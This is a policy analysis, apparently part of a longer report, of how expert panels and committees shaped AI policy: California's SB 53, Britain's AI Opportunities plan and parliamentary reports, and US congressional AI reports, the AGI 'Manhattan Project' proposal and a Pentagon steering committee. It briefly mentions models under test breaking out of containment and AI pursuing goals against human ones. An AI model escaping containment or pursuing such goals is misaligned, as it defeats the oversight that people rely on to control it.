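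The law took effect in January 2026, StateScoop reported. On its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments until 1 June 2026 on whether the law's definitions should change. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so it is not yet clear whether the legislature will keep the thresholds up to date.

### What the companies said

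Business groups found the draft easy to welcome because it was not yet tied to legislation. The Bay Area Council's *Newsom-Appointed Group Releases Draft Report on AI* praised the governor's "measured and balanced approach" and repeated the council's support for his veto.

By September, both sides were quoting the report. Anthropic wrote to legislators in support of SB 53, saying the bill followed the experts' principle of "trust but verify" without the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. It added that the law would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. Anthropic therefore had a good reason to support the law whatever the experts had written, since it would face few new costs and its competitors could no longer save money by publishing less.

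The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. In a joint letter, they said he had ignored the experts' warning about thresholds based on company size. The inconsistency was real, but they left out a passage from the same chapter, which says that exempting small businesses by headcount or revenue may be appropriate if the aim is to encourage start-ups. The Assembly committee gave that reason for adding a revenue threshold in July.

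The trade groups used the report less fairly on secrecy. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The letter says the experts warned "against this level of disclosure" and quotes their advice to be careful with details of specific vulnerabilities. That advice was about what to tell the public. A few lines later in the report, the experts say companies can give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk if officials keep it secure.

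OpenAI, Google and Meta are on neither the supporters' nor the opponents' list in the September analysis. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which could object on their behalf. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had joined the EU's code of practice or agreed to testing by a federal agency. SB 53 partly meets that request by letting the state accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. OpenAI and Meta spoke approvingly of the law after Newsom signed it.

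There is little evidence that the report changed any company's mind. Anthropic was already mildly favourable to SB 1047, and the trade groups described one of their objections as "consistent with our position" on that bill. OpenAI and Meta were friendlier to SB 53, but it required much less of them than SB 1047 would have. The report mainly gave everyone a new authority to cite for positions they already held, which Boswell would call substantiating use.

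### Did the report help the law or weaken it?

Newsom's office credits the report with leading to the law. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says the law "builds on" the report's recommendations. In a joint statement in the announcement, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes say more cautiously that SB 53 "moves us towards" their principles. Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group. The Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader in AI* (2025) also says the law follows the group's recommendations.

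But Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, described the law in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) as the end of a "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener and three advocacy groups. The sequence of events supports this, since the legislature had already passed SB 1047, which contained safety protocols, whistleblower protections and CalCompute, without help from the governor's experts. New York's legislature also passed a similar bill in 2025, the RAISE Act, with much larger penalties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

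Legislators needed the governor's signature; they did not need the report to persuade them, and its ideas were available elsewhere. Newsom had said that he would accept only rules based on evidence, and a report from his own experts let him sign a law on frontier AI without admitting that his earlier veto had been a mistake. That seems to be the report's most important effect. By Tama's criteria, the report was likely to have an effect because the executive had asked for it and its subject was narrow.

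Newsom's veto message is evidence that the report also gave cover for a weaker law. He objected mainly that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 has the same computation threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Like SB 1047, it doesn't consider whether a model is used in a risky setting. He had also demanded "severe consequences for bad actors", but then signed a law with a maximum penalty of $1 million. If those objections had decided the veto, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The more obvious difference between the bills is that SB 1047 would have stopped companies from releasing a dangerous model, while SB 53 asks them to describe their precautions.

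The report made that change easier to defend. It discussed disclosure at length and said little about licensing, bans or making companies pay for harm, so a law based on disclosure could look like the scientific choice. But the report also warned that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability, and it supported independent assessment. Wiener removed the bill's independent audits in September to satisfy opponents. The September analysis acknowledges that the audits matched the report's emphasis and that the new enforcement rules are "much more lenient" than SB 1047's.

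Both readings are therefore partly right. The report helped Newsom both to sign a safety law and to keep it weaker than the bill he had vetoed. Since that veto came before the experts began work, the realistic alternative in 2025 was probably a bill that covered whistleblowers and public computing but gave developers no safety duties.

### Committees in other states

California's report is unusual among the states. In July 2026, *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) counted 31 states that had set up committees to study AI, 18 of which had published reports. Its entry for California is a 2023 report on the benefits and risks of generative AI, so its findings do not describe the later report by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes.

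The researchers read all 18 reports and scored how fully each discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, with zero for no mention, one for a brief mention and two for a proper discussion. Benefits scored higher overall. For government services, the reports earned 83% of the possible points on benefits and 58% on risks. They mentioned no risks for agriculture. Fifteen of the 18 committees listed responsible governance as an aim, but 11 also wanted economic growth and 10 wanted better government services.

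Migineishvili and colleagues also compared the risks in the state reports with those in 65 research documents. Half of the state reports mentioned that AI may work less well for some groups, compared with 17% of the research documents. About one in six state reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research documents. None of the state reports mentioned AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, although almost half of the research documents did.

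This comparison is a little unfair to the states, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The research documents came from a collection for classifying AI's risks, while many of the committees were asked how state agencies should use chatbots and similar tools. A committee on government services has no particular reason to discuss biological weapons. Still, most states have no other official body studying AI, so if a state's committee leaves these dangers out, legislators may hear about them mainly from companies and campaigners.

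Companies were already well represented in the committees' work. New Jersey's report said that AI should benefit all parts of society and that the state should prioritize underserved communities. Of the 35 outside participants who informed it, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

Many of the recommendations were also too vague to put into law. One committee told legislators to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI" without defining misuse. Vermont's advised against new state regulations for now, and Connecticut's proposed a permanent advisory committee.

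## The British government's adviser and Parliament's committees, 2024 to 2026

After the 2024 election, British ministers asked Matt Clifford, an investor, how the country could benefit from AI. They responded to all 50 of his recommendations on the day his plan was published, though they were not required to. Two parliamentary committees, which ministers had not commissioned, later called for binding rules on AI. Ministers must respond to the committees within two months, but they can reject the recommendations.

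### Clifford's mandate

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote in a foreword that commissioning Clifford had been one of his first acts in office. Clifford's assignment was called the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and that title determined much of the content. The UK government published the plan on 13 January 2025. In it, Clifford made 30 recommendations on computing power, data, skills and regulation, 19 on getting public services and businesses to use AI, and one on building British AI companies. His first guiding principle was "Be on the side of innovators".

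Clifford's main argument is that investing too little in AI would be a worse mistake than investing too much. If AI progress slows, he reasoned, Britain will still gain from the computers it has bought and the people it has trained. If progress continues, a country without a stake in advanced AI will have to live with decisions made abroad. He called this an "asymmetric bet". Gladstone had used similar reasoning to argue for precautions, but Clifford applied it almost entirely to investment. According to the website Assured (2025), only three of the 50 recommendations contain the word "risk". In Clifford's text, one of the three is about the security and environmental impact of data centres, and the other two are about the state tolerating more risk.

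Some of the plan's figures are better supported than others. Clifford wrote that AI could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030, a figure from a consultancy's study of Google's impact on the country. His estimates of the time AI saves office workers come from interviews with business leaders. He was more careful about computing power. He wanted the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers, to grow at least 20-fold by 2030. In a footnote, he assumed that each pound would by then buy eight times as much computation, so a 20-fold larger resource would cost about two and a half times as much as the existing one. This request is modest compared with his own forecast that the computation used to train the leading models would grow about 10,000-fold between 2024 and 2029.

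### His business interests

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people set up technology companies and invests in them. Several of his recommendations would help such companies, including faster government purchasing, payment for start-ups that get through rounds of bidding, and direct state investment. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, and had helped to set up the AI Safety Institute. In the plan, he cited ARIA as a model for distributing public computing power and asked ministers to expand the institute. He included no statement of his interests.

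The best defence of choosing Clifford is his experience, and the same is true of the industry members of the EU's group and the US commission. The plan's measures would also have helped start-ups in general, including rivals of those he had backed. But the plan was published without a list of his holdings, so readers could not judge how much he stood to gain.

Prime Minister Keir Starmer appointed Clifford to advise on carrying out the plan, a post he left in the summer of 2025. Clifford drew stronger criticism in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had hired him. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, described the job as a global lobbying role in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She objected that Clifford planned to keep chairing ARIA, which spends public money on research often related to AI, and called this "a clear conflict of interest".

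The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied with a timeline. Officials learned of the job on 31 July and decided in August that Clifford could stay if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and kept ARIA's information confidential. The public heard about the job on 2 September. Clifford resigned four days later, writing that he did not want it to distract from ARIA's work, but agreed to stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. Officials barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic during that period. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, reported that MPs wanted to know how officials had cleared the arrangement. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes Onwurah's view that "questions remain".

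Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI Strategy*, complained that British start-ups would now compete with a superbly connected lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion. The complaint about the job is fair, but it is weak evidence about the plan, which Clifford had finished about 20 months earlier. The episode is more worrying for what it suggests about the checks, since officials had privately judged a set of safeguards sufficient, yet the arrangement ended within a week of becoming public.

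### What "agree" meant

Ministers published their response alongside the plan, as the next numbered paper presented to Parliament, so officials must have seen the recommendations well beforehand. Some of the answers suggest that the two documents were developed together. Clifford gave the government three months to identify some "quick wins", and the response, published the same day, listed five. He mentioned Culham, a nuclear research site near Oxford, as a possible pilot for "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get planning approval and power faster, and the government chose it in the response. The response gave the end of 2024, which had already passed, as the delivery date for his recommendation on copyright.

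Starmer wrote that he was happy to endorse the plan and "take the recommendations forward". The UK government's table marks 47 of the 50 recommendations "Agree" and two "Partially agree", and gives no verdict on the other one, although Assured reported that the government had accepted all 50. For many of the 47, the government agreed to do less than the plan had recommended.

| Clifford's recommendation | Verdict | What ministers promised |
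|---|---|---|
| Long-term computing plan with a 10-year investment commitment (1) | Agree | A strategy and a 10-year "roadmap" |
| Choose at least five public datasets to open to AI researchers (7) | Agree | To "explore" how to do it |
| Create a licensed dataset of British media for AI training (13) | Partially agree | To consider what role government might play |
| Use the visa system to attract graduates of top AI universities (21) | Partially agree | To set out an approach later; existing visas already serve many of them |
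| Expand the AI Safety Institute and quickly clarify how Britain will regulate frontier models (23) | Agree | To consult on a law and put the institute on a legal footing |
| Make the rules on using copyrighted material at least as competitive as the EU's (24) | None | A consultation, already under way |
| Require all regulators to report yearly on how they have enabled AI innovation (28) | Agree | To ask regulators with significant AI work to report |
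| Create a unit to back British AI companies, including by investing in them (50) | Agree | A unit with several tools, but no mention of direct investment |

The six answers on opening up data, apart from the one on the media dataset, use the same sentence about exploring how to take the recommendation forward. More than a dozen of the agreements commit officials only to exploring, scoping or considering something. Clifford would score 94% on the usual measure of a report's success, the share of recommendations accepted, but that figure reflects how welcome he was more than how much the government committed to do.

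### What became of the plan

Technology companies were pleased, and three of them, Vantage Data Centers, Nscale and Kyndryl, announced £14 billion of planned investment alongside the launch. The government made fair progress on the measures that needed money and land. It published its computing roadmap in July 2025, a few months late, and the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol opened fully that month. Ministers named more growth zones after Culham. The response had included no money for the unit to back British AI companies, but ministers later set aside up to £500 million for this.

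Clifford had also proposed that, if regulators remained too cautious, a central body might license trials of AI products that override the ordinary rules. This was one of his most radical suggestions. Ministers took up the idea in October 2025, when they proposed an AI Growth Lab where companies could test products with some regulations temporarily relaxed.

The government's copyright proposal met strong opposition. Its consultation favoured letting AI companies train on published work unless the owner opted out. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released a silent album in protest. The House of Lords voted several times to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they use. The government resisted, conceding only a duty to report on the subject in the law that Parliament passed that June. Clifford's two recommendations on copyright also conflicted, because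 companies that may use British material for free unless the owner objects have little reason to buy a licensed collection of it.

The government made the least progress on its promise about frontier AI. In January 2025, ministers said they would consult on a law for the most powerful models and set spring 2025 as the delivery date. The Tony Blair Institute's undated paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes the government as drafting such a bill. Britain still had no legal framework for frontier AI in November 2026, and the renamed AI Security Institute depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

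By that time Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July 2026, had abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department had been responsible for most of the plan, and the response had named it in almost every row of its table. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the new prime minister had scattered technology policy across government. Seven weeks later, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned, according to Koopman (2026) in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. The old department's agreement to a recommendation carries less weight when it is unclear which department is now responsible for carrying it out.

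### The duty to answer Parliament

A select committee is a group of legislators from several parties who examine a government department or a subject. It chooses its own inquiries, calls witnesses and publishes their evidence under their names, whereas California's experts promised their commenters anonymity. Parliament pays for the inquiries, and ministers don't control the text. No court can enforce the two-month deadline for the government's reply, and ministers can meet it by explaining why they disagree. A committee that gets a poor reply can summon the minister and ask again.

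The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House, published the first of the two 2026 reports, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, on 14 September. Its inquiry lasted more than a year and included ten hearings and over 70 written submissions. The members were concerned with harms that AI is already causing, such as sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason.

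The human rights committee's central argument was that companies that develop AI can pass legal liability on to the organisations that use it. Those organisations are badly placed to prevent harm because they often have less money, less power and less knowledge of how the system works. The committee therefore wanted the law to put the duty on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which would often be the developer. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, described the result as regulation of the entire AI supply chain.

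The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill that would ban the most dangerous uses, require advance approval for high-risk uses and require companies to check for harm. A new regulator would coordinate the existing regulators and fill the gaps between them. The scheme resembles the EU's AI Act.

The members had heard from large technology companies and the government. In a transcript published by UK Parliament, a minister argued that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where AI was going, and gave the AI Growth Lab as an example of a more flexible approach. This is a reasonable objection to writing technical limits into a statute, as Gladstone's example thresholds showed, but it is less persuasive against a rule about who is liable, because such a rule does not go out of date when a new model appears.

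### Guardrails for growth

The business committee worked much faster. On 13 October 2026 it heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and also questioned them about their work with the AI Security Institute. It heard from officials and the institute last. This order was good because the companies had to respond in public to specific accounts from named people, whereas nobody could test the accounts of the anonymous employees Gladstone cited in that way.

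Liam Byrne, the chair, already had firm views. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's announcement of the inquiry, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), quotes him as saying, "We cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control." The members agreed their report four weeks after the hearing and published it on 18 November.

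The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

- no definition of the harms and risks the country is willing to accept
- no legal power for officials to examine models
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of unreleased models
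- no required evidence of safety before release
- no compulsory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model's use
- weak safeguards for releases that cannot be undone, such as published model weights
- poor routes to compensation
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

California's law covers incident reports and whistleblowers only narrowly, and it neither requires independent checks nor grants a power to halt a model. On those last two points, the British committee is closer to Gladstone. The gap on training and containment follows directly from the summer's break-ins by models under test.

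The members argued that safety rules would make the country richer by speeding up the adoption of AI, because people and businesses will not use AI they distrust. They gave a figure similar to Clifford's, an economy up to £400 billion larger, though theirs is based on OECD estimates and would take ten years to reach. The argument suits a government that wants growth, but a few alarming incidents are not enough evidence that regulation increases trust, and consumers sometimes adopt products they say they distrust.

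The committee also proposed, all at once, new regulation of known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It asked for a government strategy to explain how these fit together. Each proposal may be sensible, but a minister who would rather not legislate could spend a year on the strategy instead and truthfully say that the committee had asked for it.

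### What ministers have said so far

The reply to the human rights committee fell due in mid-November, and the reply to the business committee is due by 18 January 2027. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, had already told Byrne in a September letter that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also confirmed that he had not written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and enclosed one of his newspaper articles. Days later he urged countries to strengthen their defences against AI threats, according to Ahmed (2026) in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government could not agree how far rules should go or which risks they should cover.

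Burnham had needed some persuading that AI should have a cabinet minister. He changed his tone after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that probably involved AI tools. On 30 November he warned that the technology could outpace human control (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). According to Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026), he proposed a rapid review of every department's cyber defences and set out four principles, including independent verification, but did not commit to new laws.

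Less than a week later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory outside testing of models before release. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports him saying that Britain depends on the most advanced American systems and should avoid rules that make them harder to get. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away. The two positions are compatible only if companies volunteer for the verification Burnham wants, and the committee had just called roughly that arrangement inadequate.

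Reynolds has a point about leverage. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside the reach of British law, and that anyone can download the Chinese models that have open weights. But a law can be worth passing even if it doesn't remove every risk. Britain could require a company that sells its models there to report incidents or let officials test them. Whether the company would then leave depends on the size of the British market and the burden of the rule.

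### Why the growth plan moved faster

Much of Clifford's success came from ministers agreeing with him in advance. They chose the subject and the author, and had apparently started on some of his proposals before he published them, much as ministers had already settled the general direction before Hall and Pesenti reported in 2017. But the government had also agreed in advance to binding rules, and those stalled. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and ministers repeated the intention when they took office and again in their answer to Clifford. Recommendation 23 had the same author as the other 49 and received the same "Agree", so its authorship cannot explain why it failed.

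Ministers accepted supercomputers more readily than a duty on companies to report incidents, even though supercomputers are expensive and the duty would cost the Treasury very little. In January 2025, though, ministers were mostly promising strategies and leaving the money to a later spending review, so agreeing required little immediate spending. A bill takes up parliamentary time and makes ministers decide exactly whom it covers.

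The change of prime minister is also a reasonable excuse for delay in the autumn of 2026, when officials were still finding out which department they worked for. But the consultation on a frontier AI law was already more than a year late when Burnham became prime minister. If Tama is right that commissions have the most influence after a crisis, the summer's incidents should also have helped the committees. But the incidents affected the prime minister's statements about AI more than his willingness to legislate.

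There is little direct evidence that lobbying by AI companies stalled the bill. There is better evidence that ministers worried about the US government. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, and Reynolds's remarks about access to American systems suggest a similar worry nearly two years later. A government that fears losing a product may hold back from regulating even if no company threatens to withdraw it.

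Copyright reform helps to separate these explanations, because it also stalled, even though it was a growth measure that ministers wanted and technology companies would have welcomed. Musicians and the House of Lords could damage the government politically over it. Most of Clifford's other proposals provided computing power, data, training or contracts, and had no comparable opponents. If organised opposition matters more than whether a proposal promotes growth or restrains companies, the business committee's best chance of a favourable reply in January is on incident reporting and whistleblowers. California's law on these already applies to the largest American developers, so a British rule would add little to their obligations.

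## Advice to the US Congress, 2024 to 2026

Much of the recent advice to Congress on AI came from its own members, who did not have to act on their recommendations. In Britain, by contrast, ministers must reply to select committees, which they do not belong to. Senators and representatives published two long reports in 2024. That November, a commission on China made a far more drastic proposal, and a year later Congress told the Pentagon to prepare for the technology covered by that proposal. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI.

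### The Senate's closed forums

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, formed a working group on AI with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Between September and December they held nine "AI Insight Forums" alongside the Senate's ordinary hearings. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Bill Gates, and union and civil rights leaders attended the first. The organisers kept reporters out, and senators in the audience could not question the guests directly. Republican senator Josh Hawley called it a "giant cocktail party" for big tech.

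More than 150 people had taken part by the end, and the later forums were less dominated by company leaders. Schumer's office published the guests' names and many of their written statements. The statements show what guests had prepared to say, but not how they answered when someone disagreed with them.

The four senators published their roadmap in May 2024. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*, summarises its priorities as more innovation, stronger national security and less harm to workers and cybersecurity. The most specific proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense. The senators took this figure from the final report of the 2018 AI commission, which had not secured the money. Congress has still not come close to spending that much.

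The roadmap was much vaguer about the dangers of AI. The senators asked Senate committees to work out when a developer should have to test a model before releasing it, and called for a better definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most of the roadmap's proposals "encourage" a committee to consider something. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and other civil society groups responded with a "shadow report" that called for enforceable rules. Their complaint was fair, since the senators had proposed a specific amount of spending on innovation but no comparable obligation for companies. But the committees control legislation in their own areas, and a working group of four senators could not write it for them.

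### The House task force

In February 2024 the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a task force on AI with 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, led it. According to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the members came from 20 committees and consulted more than 100 experts. The task force was asked to explore how the country could keep its lead in AI, "while considering guardrails that may be appropriate".

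The task force delivered its report on 17 December 2024, less than three weeks before that Congress ended. The Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024) says the members developed it in consultation with the committees responsible for each subject. The report has 253 pages, 66 findings and 89 recommendations, though Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* counts 85 recommendations. One of the report's principles was to ask whether an AI problem is new. If existing law covers the problem, the report says, the regulator for that sector should deal with it, and Congress should fill only the gaps.

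Most of the later debate was about this approach. Iyer and Hendrix (2024) collected fifteen responses in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the report a practical blueprint that set out who should regulate what. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, liked its preference for dealing with demonstrated harms before speculative ones. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a group concerned with children and technology, objected to that preference, arguing that rules that apply only after a product has hurt someone do nothing to make companies design it safely.

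Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute thought the report described the harms of AI well but offered "few meaningful policy recommendations" for dealing with them. Courtney Radsch, who directs a centre on journalism and competition, was surprised to find competition policy in an appendix of subjects to address later. She also rejected the task force's advice to leave copyright disputes to the courts.

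In a statement that Iyer and Hendrix published, the director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group concerned with extreme risks, called the report a landmark. But in a press release quoted by Fox News, the group complained that the report included too little about catastrophic risks and about when its proposed frameworks would appear. Vahid Behzadan, a computer scientist at the University of New Haven, told Fox News that the task force should have said which of its 89 recommendations mattered most. He had a point, because without an order of priority, each member of Congress can pick the convenient ones.

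The task force also avoided the most divisive question, whether a federal law should override state laws on AI. It discussed the arguments and recommended a study of existing rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, said the report "completely punts" on the subject. Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, predicted to Fox News that the states would be more aggressive than Congress in 2025.

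Albright was right. California and New York passed laws on frontier AI that year, while Congress fought over whether to block such laws. In May 2025 the House voted to suspend state regulation of AI for ten years, and in July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The task force had worked for ten months without settling whether Congress should override state AI laws, the question that divided members most.

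One AI law did follow the two reports. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Both reports had discussed such images. But the bill's sponsors introduced it in June 2024, six months before the House report, and victims had campaigned hard for it, so neither report deserves much credit.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

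The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the boldest proposal of 2024. Congress created it in 2000, while preparing to open normal trade with China, to report every year on how economic relations with China affect American security. Party leaders in both chambers choose its 12 members. It holds public hearings and is subject to the law on open advisory committees. It has no closing date, so it can return to a neglected subject the following year, unlike the 2018 AI commission, which had to disband soon after its final report.

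In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission opened the recommendations in its annual report by urging Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. It asked Congress to let the government sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give their supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in military purchasing, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The commission did not say how much the program would cost.

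The name is a little misleading. The original Manhattan Project was a secret military program in which the government owned the laboratories and the result. The commission's version would mainly have paid private companies to speed up work they were already doing.

Its evidence was also thin for a proposal of this size. The report has nearly 800 pages, and its chapter on emerging technologies discusses Chinese work on AI alongside quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries. That chapter supports the claim that China wants to lead in AI but, as the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out within days, does not establish that the Chinese government was running a crash program to build AGI. When Reuters asked about the recommendation, the commissioner Jacob Helberg said that China was racing towards AGI. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American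 military.

Two months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose founder openly wanted to build AGI, released a model close to the best American ones. This made the commission's general worry about China look more reasonable. But DeepSeek was a private company funded by an investment fund, so its success was not evidence of a Chinese state program that the US needed to match.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the proposal a "suicide race". He argued that nobody knows how to control a system that is better than people at everything, including AI research, so the country that built it first might not control it. The recommendation does not address this objection. It treats AGI as something a country acquires, like a bomb, whereas Gladstone's report of the same year had treated it as something its owner might lose control of.

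*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, also objected that China would see such a project as an attempt at permanent dominance and would try to stop it, possibly by sabotaging the data centres. But Schmidt, who had chaired the 2018 AI commission, also ran the Special Competitive Studies Project, and his own organization was calling for a national AGI program at about the same time.

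Congress has not created the program, but the Trump administration has borrowed the comparison. In November 2025 the president signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which it describes as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directs the Energy Department to build a computing platform where scientists can use AI on government research data, but it does not set AGI as a goal. Helberg had by then joined the State Department as an under secretary. Gladstone AI also took up the idea of a government AGI project in 2025. If the commission had much influence, it therefore seems to have been on how officials and advisers talked about AI. Carol Weiss thought this kind of influence was the most common and the hardest to count. In its next annual report the commission proposed another national goal, which was to be first in quantum computing by 2030.

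### The Pentagon's steering committee

Congress took a much smaller step on AGI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1535 orders the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the other members are mostly senior deputies from the armed services and the Pentagon's technology offices. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, set out what the committee must send Congress by 31 January 2027:

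- a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI, including systems that approach or reach AGI
- a forecast of the models and other technologies that could lead to AGI, from AI agents to chips modelled on the brain
- an analysis of how such systems would affect military operations, training and resources
- a strategy for using them with technical and ethical limits that keep people in charge of decisions
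- an assessment of how far adversaries may get, and of ways to counter them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) adds that the committee must work out what resources all this would need.

The committee has no budget or staff of its own. Congress gave the 2018 AI commission $10 million, but this committee has to take people and money from existing offices, and its leaders already run much of the Pentagon. It must meet at least once every three months, so it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the senior officials will hand the job to junior ones, who can write a report that satisfies the law but can't settle a dispute between the Army and the Navy.

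An advantage of asking insiders is that the deputy secretary can order the department to follow the committee's policy, which no outside commission could do. But insiders are less likely to tell Congress that the department's present course is wrong. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". His deputy would need some courage to recommend limits that slow adoption. Outsiders will not be able to watch the discussion either, since the law on open advisory committees exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials.

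Little is known about the committee's progress. The Pentagon had to establish it by 1 April 2026. In March, Senator Jim Banks, who had co-chaired the House's Future of Defense Task Force six years earlier, asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days. As of 30 June, according to Basumallik and colleagues, no public document indicated that the committee existed or had met, and nothing more appears to have been made public since. The Pentagon does not have to announce either, so the committee may exist and have met. The same law requires the Pentagon team that assesses the department's AI models to brief the defense committees within 30 days of each major milestone. If a similar rule had applied to the Pentagon committee, Congress would have known months ago whether to expect a serious report.

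The steering committee continues until the end of 2027, 11 months after its deadline, and has no other document to produce in that time. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that members of Congress use letters and hearings to make it carry out its own advice.

### The bills of 2026

On 27 April 2026, sixteen months after publishing the House task force's report, Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, the only bill acknowledged to follow from it. The bill combines more than 20 proposals, including voluntary standards, shared computing for researchers, training for workers, and penalties for AI-enabled fraud. Lieu's office says the bill acts on "many of the recommendations" in the report. Members of the House had already introduced some of the proposals as separate bills, so the report did more to collect and endorse ideas than to supply them.

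On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, a general federal law. It would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Republican supporter who had served on the task force, as saying that the draft "builds on the bipartisan House AI Task Force". He presumably meant the task force's membership and general approach, because it had not agreed on overriding state law.

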